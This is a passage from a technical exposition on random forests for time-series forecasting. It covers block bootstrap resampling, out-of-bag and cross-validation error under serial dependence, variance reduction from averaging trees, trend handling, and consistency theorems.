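As in Bühlmann's correlation example, resampling does damage if the forecaster draws blocks of the raw series and forms the pairs afterwards. Joining the blocks (1, 2, 3) and (−1, −2, 0) from the eight-value example gives the series 1, 2, 3, −1, −2, 0. With two lags and a horizon of 1, it yields four pairs:

| Lag vector | Outcome | Did it occur in the original series? |
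|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 3 | Yes |
| (3, 2) | −1 | No, the outcome was 2 |
| (−1, 3) | −2 | No, −1 came after 0 |
| (−2, −1) | 0 | Yes |

A pair with $p$ consecutive lags and a horizon of $h$ spans $p+h$ consecutive values, so each joint between blocks produces $p+h-1$ false pairs, which mix values from different blocks. With blocks of length $l$, about $(p+h-1)/l$ of all pairs are false. This share is a tenth for two lags, a horizon of 1 and blocks of 20, and 23 in 24 for twelve monthly lags, a horizon of twelve months and blocks of 24 months. Goehry and colleagues predict the college laboratory's electricity use from its values 24 and 168 hours earlier. A 24-hour block cannot contain two values that lie 24 hours apart, so resampling the raw series in such blocks would have made practically every pair false.

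Growing more trees would not fix the problem, because the false pairs bias every tree in the same direction. In the autoregression with coefficient 0.8, one lag and blocks of 20, one pair in twenty has an outcome unrelated to its lag at a horizon of 1, and the average slope falls from 0.8 to 0.76. At a horizon of 12 with blocks of 24, half of the pairs have unrelated outcomes, which halves the relation between lag and outcome.

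Goehry and colleagues avoid all this by drawing blocks of complete pairs. Some other forecasting methods can't do this, such as exponential smoothing, which updates its forecast from one observation to the next and so needs a series in time order. Goehry and colleagues describe a bagging method for exponential smoothing that removes the trend and seasonal pattern, draws moving blocks from the remainder, and then adds them back. The argument about preserving time structure applies directly to such a model. When they tried a similar approach with a forest, resampling the residuals of a preliminary forest, the forecasts got worse.

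### Neighbouring pairs enter together

Under the ordinary bootstrap, the weights of any two pairs are almost independent. Blocks make the weights of neighbouring pairs rise and fall together. The calculation is simplest for circular blocks. With $N$ pairs, each resample consists of $N/l$ blocks. A single block contains a given pair with probability $l/N$, and it contains both that pair and the one $s$ steps later with probability $(l-s)/N$, provided that $s$ is less than $l$. Adding over the independent blocks gives

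$$\operatorname{Cov}(w_i, w_{i+s}) = \left(1-\frac{s}{l}\right) - \frac{l}{N} \quad (s < l),$$

and $-l/N$ at longer gaps. Each weight still has a mean of 1, and its variance, $1 - l/N$, stays close to 1 unless the blocks take up a large part of the series. The important change is therefore in the covariance between neighbours. This also explains why blocks behaved like the ordinary bootstrap when Goehry and colleagues shuffled the training rows before drawing, since neighbours in the shuffled table no longer came from neighbouring dates.

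The effect on a forecast depends on the leaf. Hold the boundaries of a leaf $A$ fixed, let it contain $N_A$ of the original pairs, and let $e_i$ be the difference between the outcome in pair $i$ and the average outcome in the leaf. From one resample to another, the variance of the leaf's forecast is approximately

$$\frac{1}{N_A^2}\left[\sum_{i} e_i^2 + 2\sum_{s=1}^{l-1}\left(1-\frac{s}{l}\right)\sum_{i} e_i\,e_{i+s}\right],$$

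where the sums include only pairs that lie in the leaf. (The constant $-l/N$ drops out because the deviations sum to zero.) The ordinary bootstrap produces only the first sum. Blocks add variation when pairs fewer than $l$ steps apart fall in the same leaf and deviate from its average in the same direction.

In the autoregression with coefficient 0.8, this happens mostly near the top of the tree. Before any cut, when one cell holds all the pairs, the variance of the cell's average outcome is 7.0 times as large with blocks of 20 as with the ordinary bootstrap. After a single cut at zero, the ratio is about 3.4 in each of the two cells. Blocks also make the number of pairs in a cell vary more. Of 400 pairs, about 200 have a latest value above zero, and the standard deviation of that number across resamples is 10 with the ordinary bootstrap and about 23 with blocks of 20. One tree may therefore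 have far more data than another in the upper half of the range, and can divide that half more finely.

Blocks also create trees that lack an entire episode. A resample omits a run of $d$ consecutive pairs only if no block starts at any of the $l+d-1$ positions from which it would reach the run. Since there are $N/l$ blocks, the probability is

$$\left(1-\frac{l+d-1}{N}\right)^{N/l} \approx \exp\left(-\frac{l+d-1}{l}\right).$$

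Suppose a daily series contains one week of extreme cold. With blocks of 14 days, a length that Goehry and colleagues tried on French electricity demand, about 24% of the trees are trained without any data from that week. With the ordinary bootstrap, only about one tree in 1,100 misses the whole week. Block resampling therefore produces many more trees that forecast as if the cold week had never happened.

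Goehry and colleagues warn that very long blocks leave too little diversity among the trees. At the extreme, a circular block as long as the series contains every pair exactly once, so all trees would have identical training data. At moderate lengths, the loss of diversity should be small for moving or circular blocks. In a year of daily data, 60-day blocks reduce the variance of a weight only from 1 to 0.84. The warning applies more strongly to non-overlapping blocks, since a year contains only six of that length. Goehry and colleagues dropped this scheme from their French test because it gave less diverse trees. They judge diversity from how the samples are constructed and from forecast errors, without measuring how much the trees' forecasts differ.

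### Out-of-bag error

For a single pair, $d=1$, the formula above gives $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, at every block length. Blocks therefore leave the share of out-of-bag pairs unchanged, but they bunch those pairs together. For a pair and its successor, $d=2$, the probability that the resample omits both is $\exp(-(l+1)/l)$. Dividing by $e^{-1}$ gives the probability that the successor is out-of-bag when the pair itself is:

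$$P(w_{i+1}=0 \mid w_i=0) \approx \exp(-1/l).$$

By the same reasoning, the next $s$ pairs are all out-of-bag with probability $\exp(-s/l)$. The same holds for the previous $s$ pairs. The two directions are nearly independent, so the average distance to the nearest training pair is $1/(1-e^{-2/l})$.

| Block length | Probability that the next pair is also out-of-bag | Average steps to the nearest training pair |
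|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary bootstrap) | 0.37 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 4.0 |
| 24 | 0.96 | 12.5 |
| 48 | 0.98 | 24.5 |

To see why distance matters, write $Y_i = f(X_i) + U_i$ as before. The expected squared error of a tree $T$ on an out-of-bag pair is

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y_i - T(X_i))^2] = \mathbb{E}[U_i^2] + \mathbb{E}[(f(X_i)-T(X_i))^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[U_i\,T(X_i)].$$

The forecaster wants to know the sum of the first two terms, the noise and the tree's own error. With independent data the last term is zero, because the training pairs contain no information about $U_i$. If the errors of nearby training pairs are positively correlated with $U_i$, then $T(X_i)$ tends to be too high when $U_i$ is positive and too low when it is negative, which makes the out-of-bag error too small.

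Correlation between neighbouring pairs can make the out-of-bag error much too low. In two-step forecasts of the autoregression, the outcomes of neighbouring pairs share one random shock, and their errors have a correlation of 0.49. Suppose an out-of-bag pair falls in a narrow leaf with five training pairs, one of which is its neighbour, and no other errors are correlated. If the errors have variance $\sigma^2$, the tree's expected squared error on an unrelated new pair is $1.2\sigma^2$, of which $0.2\sigma^2$ comes from averaging only five outcomes. On the out-of-bag pair, the correlation lowers the expected squared error by $(2 \times 0.49/5)\sigma^2$, or about $0.2\sigma^2$, to $1.0\sigma^2$. This is the expected squared error of the true regression function on new data.

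The successor of an out-of-bag pair is in the training data with probability 0.63 under the ordinary bootstrap and 0.04 with blocks of 24. At a horizon of two steps, blocks therefore remove most of the overlap in shocks between out-of-bag and training pairs. They remove less at long horizons. With hourly data and a 24-hour horizon, the errors of pairs up to 23 hours apart share shocks, and with blocks of 24 only about 15% of out-of-bag pairs have no training pair within that distance. A forecaster could use longer blocks, or compute the error only from out-of-bag pairs that are at least $h$ steps from any training pair.

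Even then, out-of-bag testing is easier than real forecasting in one respect. An out-of-bag pair usually has training pairs both before and after it, whereas a real forecast has only earlier pairs, the newest of them $h$ steps old. If the series changes gradually, the later pairs give the forest an advantage it won't have in real forecasting. Many forecasters instead test on a final stretch of the series, which leaves less data for training but mimics the real task. *Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Models*, an extensive comparison of such methods, reports that the field has no agreed approach.

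Out-of-bag pairs can also be used to rank the predictors. The standard method shuffles one predictor's values among the out-of-bag pairs and records how much the error rises. Goehry and colleagues propose shuffling whole blocks instead, so that each predictor keeps its short-run pattern. Because out-of-bag runs differ in length, their method keeps runs of length $l$, cuts a random stretch of length $l$ from longer ones, and discards shorter ones. With circular blocks of length 24, about 62% of runs are too short to keep.

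In their laboratory data, this method gave the hour of day zero importance when the blocks did not overlap, even though the series had an obvious daily pattern. Every 24-hour block started at the same hour, so swapping blocks left the hour-of-day column unchanged. They advise against using non-overlapping blocks to measure importance.

### Why dependence may matter little in a small leaf

There is a good argument that blocks make little difference to one-step forecasts. Suppose that the lag vector contains every past value that affects the outcome, so that nothing known at the time predicts the error. In a small leaf, where the lag vectors are nearly alike, the deviations $e_i$ consist almost entirely of these errors. The products $e_i e_{i+s}$ then average out to zero, and so do the extra terms that blocks add to the variance. In the autoregression, one small leaf holds the 5% of pairs whose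 latest value is closest to zero. Its forecast varies practically as much with ordinary resampling as with blocks of 20, whereas at the top of the tree the ratio between the two is 7.0.

Even when errors are correlated, a small leaf weakens the effect of dependence because its pairs come mostly from scattered dates, as they do in a kernel smoother. In the same example, when a pair falls in the leaf, the next pair in time also falls there only about 8% of the time, not much more than the 5% for a pair from an unrelated date. The statistician Jeffrey Hart called this effect "whitening by windowing".

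Theorems about other local methods support the argument. In *Nonparametric Time Series Regression*, Truong studied local polynomial regression, which fits a polynomial to the observations near each point. For a function of $d$ variables that is $k$ times differentiable, its typical error in a stationary series can shrink like $n^{-k/(2k+d)}$. This result extends Charles Stone's earlier optimal rates to time series. With one lag and two derivatives, the rate is $n^{-2/5}$.

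*Regression-type inference in nonparametric autoregression* (Kreiss and Neumann, 1998) proved that a local polynomial estimate in a nonlinear autoregression is well approximated by the same estimate in an ordinary regression model. A bootstrap therefore only has to "mimic the structure of a nonparametric regression model", not reproduce the time series itself. The paper's example is the wild bootstrap, which multiplies each residual by its own random factor instead of using one factor for each block.

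These results do not automatically carry over to forests. A kernel smoother or local polynomial uses a window that the analyst sets around $x$, while a tree's cell boundaries depend on the outcomes. A leaf with few pairs can also be wide. A tree that divides 400 pairs into leaves of five makes six or seven cuts on the way to a typical leaf. If there are twelve lags, at least five remain uncut, and the pairs in the leaf may differ widely on those lags.

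The argument is weakest near the top of the tree, where the cells are large and the averages that decide the first cuts resemble whole-sample statistics more than local ones. *Properties of the nonparametric autoregressive bootstrap* examines a bootstrap that imitates the complete dependence structure of the series. Unlike regression-type bootstraps, it works for parametric statistics, such as regression coefficients, as well as for kernel estimates. Bühlmann reports a proof by Christian Accola that the block bootstrap estimates the variance of a kernel smoother at a faster rate than the local bootstrap does. The faster rate helps in measuring the smoother's uncertainty but does not imply that the smoother is more accurate.

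### Can ordinary out-of-bag error be trusted?

The same condition on the errors appears in research on cross-validation. In $K$-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the rows into $K$ groups and tests on each group a model trained on the others. As with the out-of-bag error, the test rows are usually scattered among the training rows. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, showed that the standard procedure is valid for purely autoregressive models with uncorrelated errors. In their experiments, it compared favourably with testing on later data and with techniques designed for time series. This suggests the ordinary out-of-bag error is also reasonable for one-step forecasts when the forest has all the relevant lags.

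Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, disputes that unpredictable errors are enough to make the term $\mathbb{E}[U_i\,T(X_i)]$ zero. In the eight-value example, leaving out the pair for $t=3$ removes the value 2 as an outcome, but it remains in the next two rows as a lag. More generally, an error affects all later values of the series, including those in the training data. The term therefore need not be zero, except for the last observation, which has no later values to affect.

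Lusompa shows this bias for leave-one-out cross-validation of an autoregression of order one, using the correct model. The bias can differ between models and so change which one looks best. It fades as the series grows, and Lusompa does not estimate its size, so the result is more a reason for caution with short series than evidence against ordinary cross-validation. Lusompa suggests block versions of cross-validation for analysts concerned about the bias.

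### Long horizons, missing lags and slow predictors

Forecasts more than one step ahead violate the condition on the errors even when the lag vector is complete, because the outcomes of neighbouring pairs depend on some of the same future shocks. For twelve-step forecasts of the autoregression, blocks of 20 increase the variance of the forecast in the 5% leaf by about 36%. This increase is small compared with the one at the top of the tree, because few neighbouring pairs fall in the same leaf.

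Missing lags have a similar effect at any horizon. If electricity use depends on its value a week earlier and the forecaster supplies only yesterday's, last week's influence becomes part of the error and makes errors correlated from one day to the next. This correlation can often be detected in the residuals. R Documentation's *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model* describes a function that follows Bergmeir and colleagues' method and adds a Ljung–Box test, which checks whether residuals are correlated over time. According to the documentation, significant correlation means that the model is too simple and that its cross-validated errors should not be used, because they may be too low. *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* gives a more general criterion for when standard cross-validation is suitable, and a correction for many cases where it is not.

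Correlated errors have the greatest effect when the predictors move slowly, because neighbouring pairs then tend to fall in the same leaf. If the predictor has an autocorrelation of 0.99 instead of 0.8, a pair in the 5% leaf has its successor there about 33% of the time. With this predictor, if the errors are independent of it and have autocorrelation $0.8^s$ at gap $s$, blocks of 20 make the variance of the leaf's forecast about 2.3 times as large as the ordinary bootstrap does. In the extreme case, the predictor is the date itself, and a leaf is a stretch of consecutive observations. Its forecast is then the mean of a short autocorrelated series, which is the problem that block resampling was invented for. If the predictor moves slowly but the errors are unpredictable, the number of pairs in each leaf varies more between trees, but the leaf averages vary about as much as under ordinary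 resampling.

The college laboratory example meets all three conditions. Goehry and colleagues forecast the laboratory's hourly load 24 hours ahead, using only two past loads alongside other predictors such as the temperature and the day of the year. In their tests on thousands of monthly and quarterly series, they used no lags and supplied only the date and the season, to keep the data as far from exchangeable as possible. Block resampling can change a forest most in such settings, so any gain in accuracy there would be weak evidence of a gain in one-step forecasts from a full set of lags.

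## What averaging the tree forecasts achieves

Block resampling makes the trees in a forest differ more from one another. Whether this improves the forecast depends on how the trees' errors combine when the forest averages their forecasts. Averaging reduces variance only to a certain level, and it does not reduce errors that all the trees share.

### The variance of an average

Suppose each tree's forecast at a lag vector $x$ has variance $s^2$, and the forecasts of any two trees have correlation $r$. As with the mean of a series, the variance of the average is the sum of all the covariances divided by the squared number of terms. Among $B$ trees there are $B$ variances equal to $s^2$ and $B(B-1)$ covariances equal to $rs^2$, so

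$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}T_b(x)\right) = \frac{Bs^2 + B(B-1)\,rs^2}{B^2} = rs^2 + \frac{(1-r)s^2}{B}.$$

With 500 trees, $r=0.6$ and $s^2=1$, the variance of the average is about 0.60. Extra randomness in the trees might raise $s^2$ to 1.2 and lower $r$ to 0.4. The variance of the average then falls to about 0.48, even though each tree is worse. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2009) use this formula in *The Elements of Statistical Learning* to explain why Breiman's forest chooses each cut from only a few random predictors. They put typical correlations at 0.05 or less, far lower than in this example.

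The formula holds even when the observations are dependent, because it requires only that all trees have the same variance and all pairs of trees have the same covariance. Both conditions hold when the same random procedure generates every tree.

### Which randomness the correlation covers

The variance and the correlation are both taken over repeated draws of the training data and the random choices made in growing the trees. A forecaster can imagine drawing many new series from the same process, growing two trees on each, and evaluating both at the same $x$. Across series, the two forecasts tend to be high or low together because both trees were grown on the same data.

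Within a single series there is no such correlation. Once the data are fixed, each tree is an independent draw, so the covariance between two trees is zero. Hastie and colleagues warn that it is easy to confuse $r$ with the correlation between the fitted trees of one forest. They give the relation

$$r = \frac{V_{\text{between}}}{V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}}},$$

where $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance, from one training set to another, of a forest with infinitely many trees, and $V_{\text{within}}$ is the average variance among trees grown on the same training set. Since $s^2$ is the sum of the two, $rs^2$ equals $V_{\text{between}}$ and $(1-r)s^2$ equals $V_{\text{within}}$. The spread of the trees in a fitted forest therefore gives an estimate of $V_{\text{within}}$, the part that averaging removes, and says nothing direct about the part that remains.

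More varied trees are therefore not an advantage in themselves. A tree with no cuts, for example, forecasts the mean of its resample. In the earlier example of 400 autocorrelated values, the variance of the sample mean, multiplied by 400, was 8.9. Ordinary resampling adds about 1 to this, and circular blocks of 20 add about 7. The correlation between two resampled means is therefore 8.9/9.9, or 0.90, with the ordinary bootstrap and 8.9/15.9, or 0.56, with blocks. In both cases, the average of many resampled means converges to the original sample mean, so its scaled variance is still 8.9. Blocks lower the correlation between trees but raise the variance of each tree, and the two effects cancel exactly. Any benefit from blocks has to come from the cuts, because resampling can change what the average converges to only through them.

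O'Connell (2026), in *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures*, derives the same variance formula with the predictors held fixed, so that only the outcomes and the tree-growing process are random. This suits a designed experiment better than a time series, where lagged outcomes serve as predictors and an analyst cannot vary the outcomes while holding the predictors fixed.

### What more trees cannot remove

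As $B$ grows, $(1-r)s^2/B$ shrinks to zero, but $rs^2$ does not change. The bias does not change either, because the average of identically distributed forecasts has the same expected value as each forecast. If the trees forecast too low on average at some lag vector, the forest also forecasts too low on average there.

Scornet (2014), in *On the asymptotics of random forests*, gives the exact gap between a forest of $B$ trees and an infinite one. Let $R_B$ and $R_\infty$ be their expected squared distances from the true regression function. Then

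$$R_B = R_\infty + \frac{1}{B}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(T(X)\mid \text{data}, X)\right].$$

The expectation is $V_{\text{within}}$ averaged over lag vectors. Scornet also bounds the gap:

$$0 \le R_B - R_\infty \le \frac{8}{B}\left(\|f\|_\infty^2 + \sigma^2(1+4\log N)\right),$$

where $\|f\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of the regression function, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the errors and $N$ is the number of pairs. The theorem assumes independent pairs, predictors between 0 and 1, a bounded regression function, and normal errors that are independent of the predictors. The logarithm appears because a tree's forecast can be as extreme as the most extreme outcome, and the largest of $N$ normal errors grows slowly with $N$.

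The bound is loose. With $\|f\|_\infty$ and $\sigma^2$ both equal to 1, 400 pairs and 500 trees, it is 0.42, whereas the gap in the worked examples above was about 0.001. The theorem also doesn't cover the autoregression, because $0.8x$ is unbounded when the errors are normal. A cruder argument covers any series. All the trees' forecasts lie between the smallest and largest training outcomes, so their variance is at most $w^2/4$, where $w$ is the difference between those two outcomes. In the eight-value series the horizon-1 outcomes range from −2 to 3, so for that training set 500 trees add at most 6.25/500, or 0.0125, to the expected squared error.

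In practice, a few hundred trees are usually enough. On California housing data, Hastie and colleagues found that the error stabilised at about 200 trees. They accept the common claim that adding trees does not make a forest overfit, but note that even a forest of infinitely many trees can fit noise if the trees are too deep.

### The price of random predictors

Considering fewer predictors at each cut lowers the correlation between trees and usually raises their bias. *When do Random Forests work?* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) measures both effects in simulations with independent observations. It compares forests that consider one random predictor at each cut with bagging, which considers all predictors. The table gives the results for a linear function of five predictors and training sets of 100 observations, at two ratios of signal variance to noise variance.

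| | Bagging, ratio 1 | Forest, ratio 1 | Bagging, ratio 6 | Forest, ratio 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of one tree | 7.03 | 7.03 | 3.11 | 3.57 |
| Correlation between trees | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Variance of the average | 1.06 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Squared bias | 0.66 | 1.13 | 0.93 | 1.32 |
| Mean squared error, noise included | 6.70 | 6.63 | 2.20 | 2.34 |

At the higher signal-to-noise ratio, the forest's individual trees vary more than the bagged trees, but their average varies less than half as much as the bagged average. The forest still has the larger error, because its squared bias rises by more than its variance falls. In noisier data, variance matters more and the forest has the smaller error, though only by about 1% at a ratio of 1.

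The evidence is more favourable to forests when predictors are correlated, as lags are. In a similar simulation with 250 observations, bagging's error exceeded the forest's by 0.4% when the predictors were independent and by 5.6% when each pair had a correlation of 0.5. Revelas and colleagues suggest that passing over a good predictor does less harm when the others carry much of the same information. Correlation also offset the harm from irrelevant predictors. For a curved function with five relevant predictors and 55 irrelevant ones, bagging's error was 10.6% below the forest's at zero correlation and 0.3% above it at a correlation of 0.9. This correlated case is the closest to forecasting, because a long lag vector often contains many irrelevant lags that are correlated with the relevant ones. However, the simulation used independent rows and gave every pair of predictors the same correlation.

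Klusowski and Tian show in *Large Scale Prediction with Decision Trees* (2021) that considering only $q$ of the $p$ predictors, chosen at random, at each cut raises their upper bound on the error by at most a factor of $p/q$, which is 3 at the usual default. Neither this bound nor any existing consistency proof for time series accounts for the gain from averaging less correlated trees.

### Mei, Fan and Lv on random feature selection

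Mei, Fan and Lv (2026) analyze the random choice of predictors in more detail in *Exogenous Randomness Empowering Random Forests*. Their forests are simpler than Breiman's. The observations are independent, every tree uses all of them without resampling, and the rules for cutting do not depend on the training data. The trees differ only through what they call exogenous randomness, which comes from drawing predictors at random or from breaking ties between equally good cuts.

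For this setting, they derive finite-sample expansions of the mean squared error of trees and forests, as well as necessary and sufficient conditions for consistency. When the true function is linear and the predictors are independent, the expansions are more explicit and give an upper bound on the error, with rates of convergence.

Mei and colleagues found, mainly through simulations guided by this theory, that random selection reduced both the bias and the variance of forests compared with individual trees. This is compatible with the rule that averaging leaves bias unchanged, because the two use different definitions of bias. Mei and colleagues define bias for a given partition into leaves, whereas Hastie and colleagues average over partitions first.

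Suppose the true regression function equals 1 at the current lag vector, and its average over the leaf containing that vector is 1.4 in half of the trees and 0.8 in the other half. Given the partition, the trees' biases are 0.4 and −0.2, and the average squared bias is 0.10. The forest's bias is 0.1, with a square of 0.01, so averaging removes nine tenths of the squared bias. Under the definition of Hastie and colleagues, the squared bias is 0.01 for both a single tree and the forest, and the other 0.09 is part of the single tree's variance. Averaging reduces the total error by the same amount under either definition.

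Mei and colleagues also found that adding irrelevant predictors could improve a forest. But when Revelas and colleagues studied cuts chosen from the data, with independent predictors, adding irrelevant ones increased the error of both bagging and forests for all three functions they tried. The second result is more relevant to a forecaster using Breiman's forest, which also chooses its cuts from the data. Mei and colleagues' explicit results for linear functions also exclude ordinary lag vectors, whose entries are not independent.

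### The forecast as a weighted average of past outcomes

Since each tree's forecast is an average of training outcomes, the forest's forecast is a weighted average of them:

$$\hat f_h(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,Y_i, \qquad \alpha_i(x) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{w_{b,i}\,\mathbf{1}\{i \in A_b(x)\}}{\sum_j w_{b,j}\,\mathbf{1}\{j \in A_b(x)\}}.$$

The leaf $A_b(x)$ and the resampling counts $w_{b,i}$ are the same as in the earlier formula for a single tree, with $b$ marking the tree. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the pair lies in the leaf and 0 otherwise. The weights are never negative and sum to one. A pair gets a large weight if it often shares a small leaf with $x$.

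The two trees grown earlier on the eight-value series illustrate the calculation. At the current lag vector (0, −2), the tree grown on the full table averages the outcomes of the pairs for $t$ = 5, 6 and 7, so each pair has a weight of 1/3. In the tree grown on the bootstrap sample, the leaf contains only copies of the pair for $t=7$, so that pair has a weight of 1. The average weights over the two trees are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. With outcomes of −1, −2 and 0, these weights give −0.5, the same forecast as before.

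Resampling changes the weights but not the lag vector at which the forest evaluates them. Each tree learns from its own resample, but every tree forecasts from the latest observed lag vector. Using the last row of a resample instead would be a mistake. For example, the resample that joined the runs $t$ = 2 to 4 and $t$ = 3 to 5 ends with the lag vector (0, 2), which would give a forecast for time 6, and that time has already passed.

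### Why a forest cannot follow a trend

Because of these weights, a forest, like a single tree, cannot forecast more than the largest training outcome. For example, with one lag and a horizon of 1, the series 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20 gives the training outcomes 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. No forest trained on them can forecast more than 20, although the next value on the trend is 22.

The forest's forecast doesn't even reach 20. If the algorithm keeps splitting until each leaf contains only one distinct pair, each tree forecasts the outcome of the latest pair in its resample, and these forecasts average 19.2 over all possible ordinary bootstrap samples. Block resampling makes the problem worse. With 400 pairs on a straight line, the latest pair in an ordinary resample is on average 0.6 steps from the end of the data. With blocks of 20, the average distance is about 7 steps for circular blocks and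 18 for moving blocks, which seldom include the final pairs. This distance adds to the forecasts' lag behind the trend.

Martínez and Frías (2026), in *Automated univariate time series forecasting with regression trees*, show how much this matters on 23,000 yearly series from M4, a forecasting competition. In about 76% of the series, at least one of the six values to be forecast lay outside the range of the earlier data. They fitted single trees with five lags and applied them repeatedly to produce the forecasts. The table gives the mean absolute error of the forecasts, divided by the mean absolute error on the training data of one-step forecasts that assume no change.

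| Treatment of the trend | Mean scaled error | Median scaled error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.90 | 6.58 |
| Differencing where a test indicates it | 4.02 | 2.67 |
| Subtracting the mean of the lags | 3.39 | 2.47 |
| Dividing by the mean of the lags | 4.56 | 3.30 |

### Differencing and detrending

Differencing replaces each value with its change from the previous value. For a direct forecast $h$ steps ahead, the forecaster can train the forest on $Y_{t+h}-Y_t$ and add the predicted change to the latest value. In the example, every one-step change is 2, so the forecast is 20 + 2 = 22. The forest's limit now applies to changes instead of levels. It cannot forecast a larger rise than any in the training data, so it cannot keep up with a series whose growth accelerates.

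Unnecessary differencing also discards information. In the autoregression with coefficient 0.8 and normal errors, the best forecast from the latest change alone has an error variance 10% higher than the best forecast from the latest level. Keeping the levels in the lag vector avoids this loss, but if the series is trending, the current levels may lie outside the range of the training data.

The most accurate treatment in the table subtracts the mean of each lag vector from its lags and its outcome, then adds the current mean back to the forecast. With two lags, the current mean in the example is 19 and every adjusted outcome is 3, so the forecast is again 22. The comparison with differencing is not quite even, because Martínez and Frías differenced only the series that failed a test for stationarity but applied the other treatments to every series.

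With the lag means subtracted, averaging 25 bagged trees reduced the mean scaled error from 3.39 to 3.35, and a random forest of 500 trees reduced it to 3.17. Exponential smoothing and ARIMA, two standard statistical methods, scored 3.44 and 3.40. On these series, handling the trend mattered far more than averaging the trees, and doing so allowed a forest to compete with the standard methods.

Detrending fits an explicit trend, trains the forest on what is left, and adds the extrapolated trend to the forest's forecast. *Forecasting with sktime* (2020) describes software that can use any forecasting method as the trend model, subtracting its forecasts and passing on the residuals. In the example, a straight line fits the series exactly and again gives 22. But only the trend model extrapolates, so if growth slows after the training period, the error increases with the horizon and the forest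 cannot correct it. Boosted trees also need detrending, as *Improved Sales Forecasting using Trend and Seasonality Decomposition with LightGBM* (2023) points out for retail sales that rose over 1,941 days.

### Local linear forests

Another remedy changes the calculation inside the forest. Researchers proposed fitting a linear regression in each leaf of a tree as early as 1992. Friedberg, Tibshirani and colleagues (2018), in *Local Linear Forests*, instead fit one regression around the current lag vector $x$, using the weights from the whole forest:

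$$\min_{\mu,\theta}\; \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\left(Y_i - \mu - (X_i-x)\theta\right)^2 + \lambda\|\theta\|^2.$$

The forecast $\mu$ is the height of the fitted line at $x$, $\theta$ is the line's slope, and the penalty $\lambda$ keeps the slope small. The method also modifies the cuts, choosing them from the residuals of a regression in each cell, so that the trees do not use them to fit the linear part of the signal.

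In the trending example, suppose the forest gives equal weight to the last two pairs, (16, 18) and (18, 20). The ordinary forecast is 19. With no penalty, the line through the two points gives a forecast of 22 at the current value of 20. With $\lambda=1$ the forecast is 20.5, and it approaches 19 as $\lambda$ grows.

The unpenalised forecast of 22 equals $2\times 20 - 1\times 18$, so its weights are 2 and −1. They still sum to one, but the negative weight lets the forecast leave the range of the outcomes and also magnifies noise. If the two outcomes have independent errors with variance $\sigma^2$, the error variance of the forecast is $5\sigma^2$, compared with $0.5\sigma^2$ for the simple average.

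Friedberg and colleagues designed the method to estimate smooth functions, which an ordinary forest approximates with steps, and to predict near the edge of the data, where all the neighbours lie on one side. When a series has a trend, every new forecast falls at that edge. They choose the penalty by cross-validation, but for a trending series the forecaster should test on data that come after the training data. Test pairs scattered through the series would rarely require extrapolation, so they would favour too heavy a penalty.

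## What the consistency theorems for independent data prove

Averaging removes the differences among trees, but the average can still be far from the true regression function. A consistency theorem gives conditions under which this error goes to zero as the sample grows. Nearly all such theorems for forests assume i.i.d. pairs. They differ in the kind of convergence they establish and in how closely the forest they cover resembles Breiman's.

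### Kinds of convergence

Let $\hat f_N$ be the forest grown on $N$ pairs and $f$ the true regression function. The forest is mean-square consistent if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat f_N(X)-f(X))^2\right] \to 0 \quad \text{as } N \to \infty,$$

where $X$ is a new lag vector, independent of the training data but with the same distribution as the lag vectors in it. The forest is pointwise consistent if $\hat f_N(x)$ converges to $f(x)$ at each fixed $x$, and uniformly consistent if the largest error over all lag vectors, $\sup_x|\hat f_N(x)-f(x)|$, goes to zero. Pointwise and uniform results have a weak form, in which the probability of an error above any given size goes to zero, and a strong form, in which the error itself goes to zero with probability one.

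Two artificial estimates show how mean-square, pointwise and uniform convergence differ. Let the only predictor be uniform between 0 and 1, and suppose an estimate is wrong by 1 from 0 to $1/N$ and exact elsewhere. Its mean squared error is $1/N$, which goes to zero, but its error at 0 is always 1. If the estimate is instead wrong by 1 strictly between $1/N$ and $2/N$, the error at every fixed point is eventually zero but the largest error is always 1, so the estimate converges pointwise but not uniformly. A forecaster evaluates the estimate at a single point, the latest lag vector, so an estimate that is consistent in mean square can still give bad forecasts in rare conditions, such as the start of a recession.

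Consistency alone does not indicate how much data a forest needs. A convergence rate gives part of the answer by bounding the error by a constant times, say, $N^{-2/5}$. Rates can be very slow: if the squared error falls like $1/\log N$, halving its value at 400 pairs takes 160,000. Asymptotic normality describes the distribution of the error at a fixed $x$:

$$\frac{\hat f_N(x)-f(x)}{\sigma_N(x)} \to \mathcal N(0,1).$$

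With an estimate of $\sigma_N(x)$, this gives a confidence interval for $f(x)$, but not for the next outcome, which also contains noise. None of these properties guarantees accuracy in a given sample. For example, a forest that forecast zero until it had a billion pairs and worked normally after that would still have all of these properties.

### A theorem for forests close to Breiman's

Scornet, Biau and Vert (2015), in *Consistency of random forests*, gave what they believed to be the first consistency proof for a forest that chooses its cuts as Breiman's does, by their effect on the outcomes. They assume $N$ independent pairs that follow

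$$Y = \sum_{j=1}^{p} f_j(X^{(j)}) + U,$$

where the $p$ predictors are independent of each other and uniform between 0 and 1, each $f_j$ is continuous, and $U$ is normal noise with mean zero and constant variance, independent of the predictors. A regression function of this form is additive, which means that the effect of one predictor does not depend on the values of the others. The autoregression with coefficient 0.8 has an additive regression function, although its lags are neither uniform nor independent.

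Each tree uses $a_N$ pairs, drawn without replacement, and stops growing when it has $t_N$ leaves. The forest averages infinitely many such trees. It is mean-square consistent if

$$a_N \to \infty, \qquad t_N \to \infty, \qquad \frac{t_N(\log a_N)^9}{a_N} \to 0.$$

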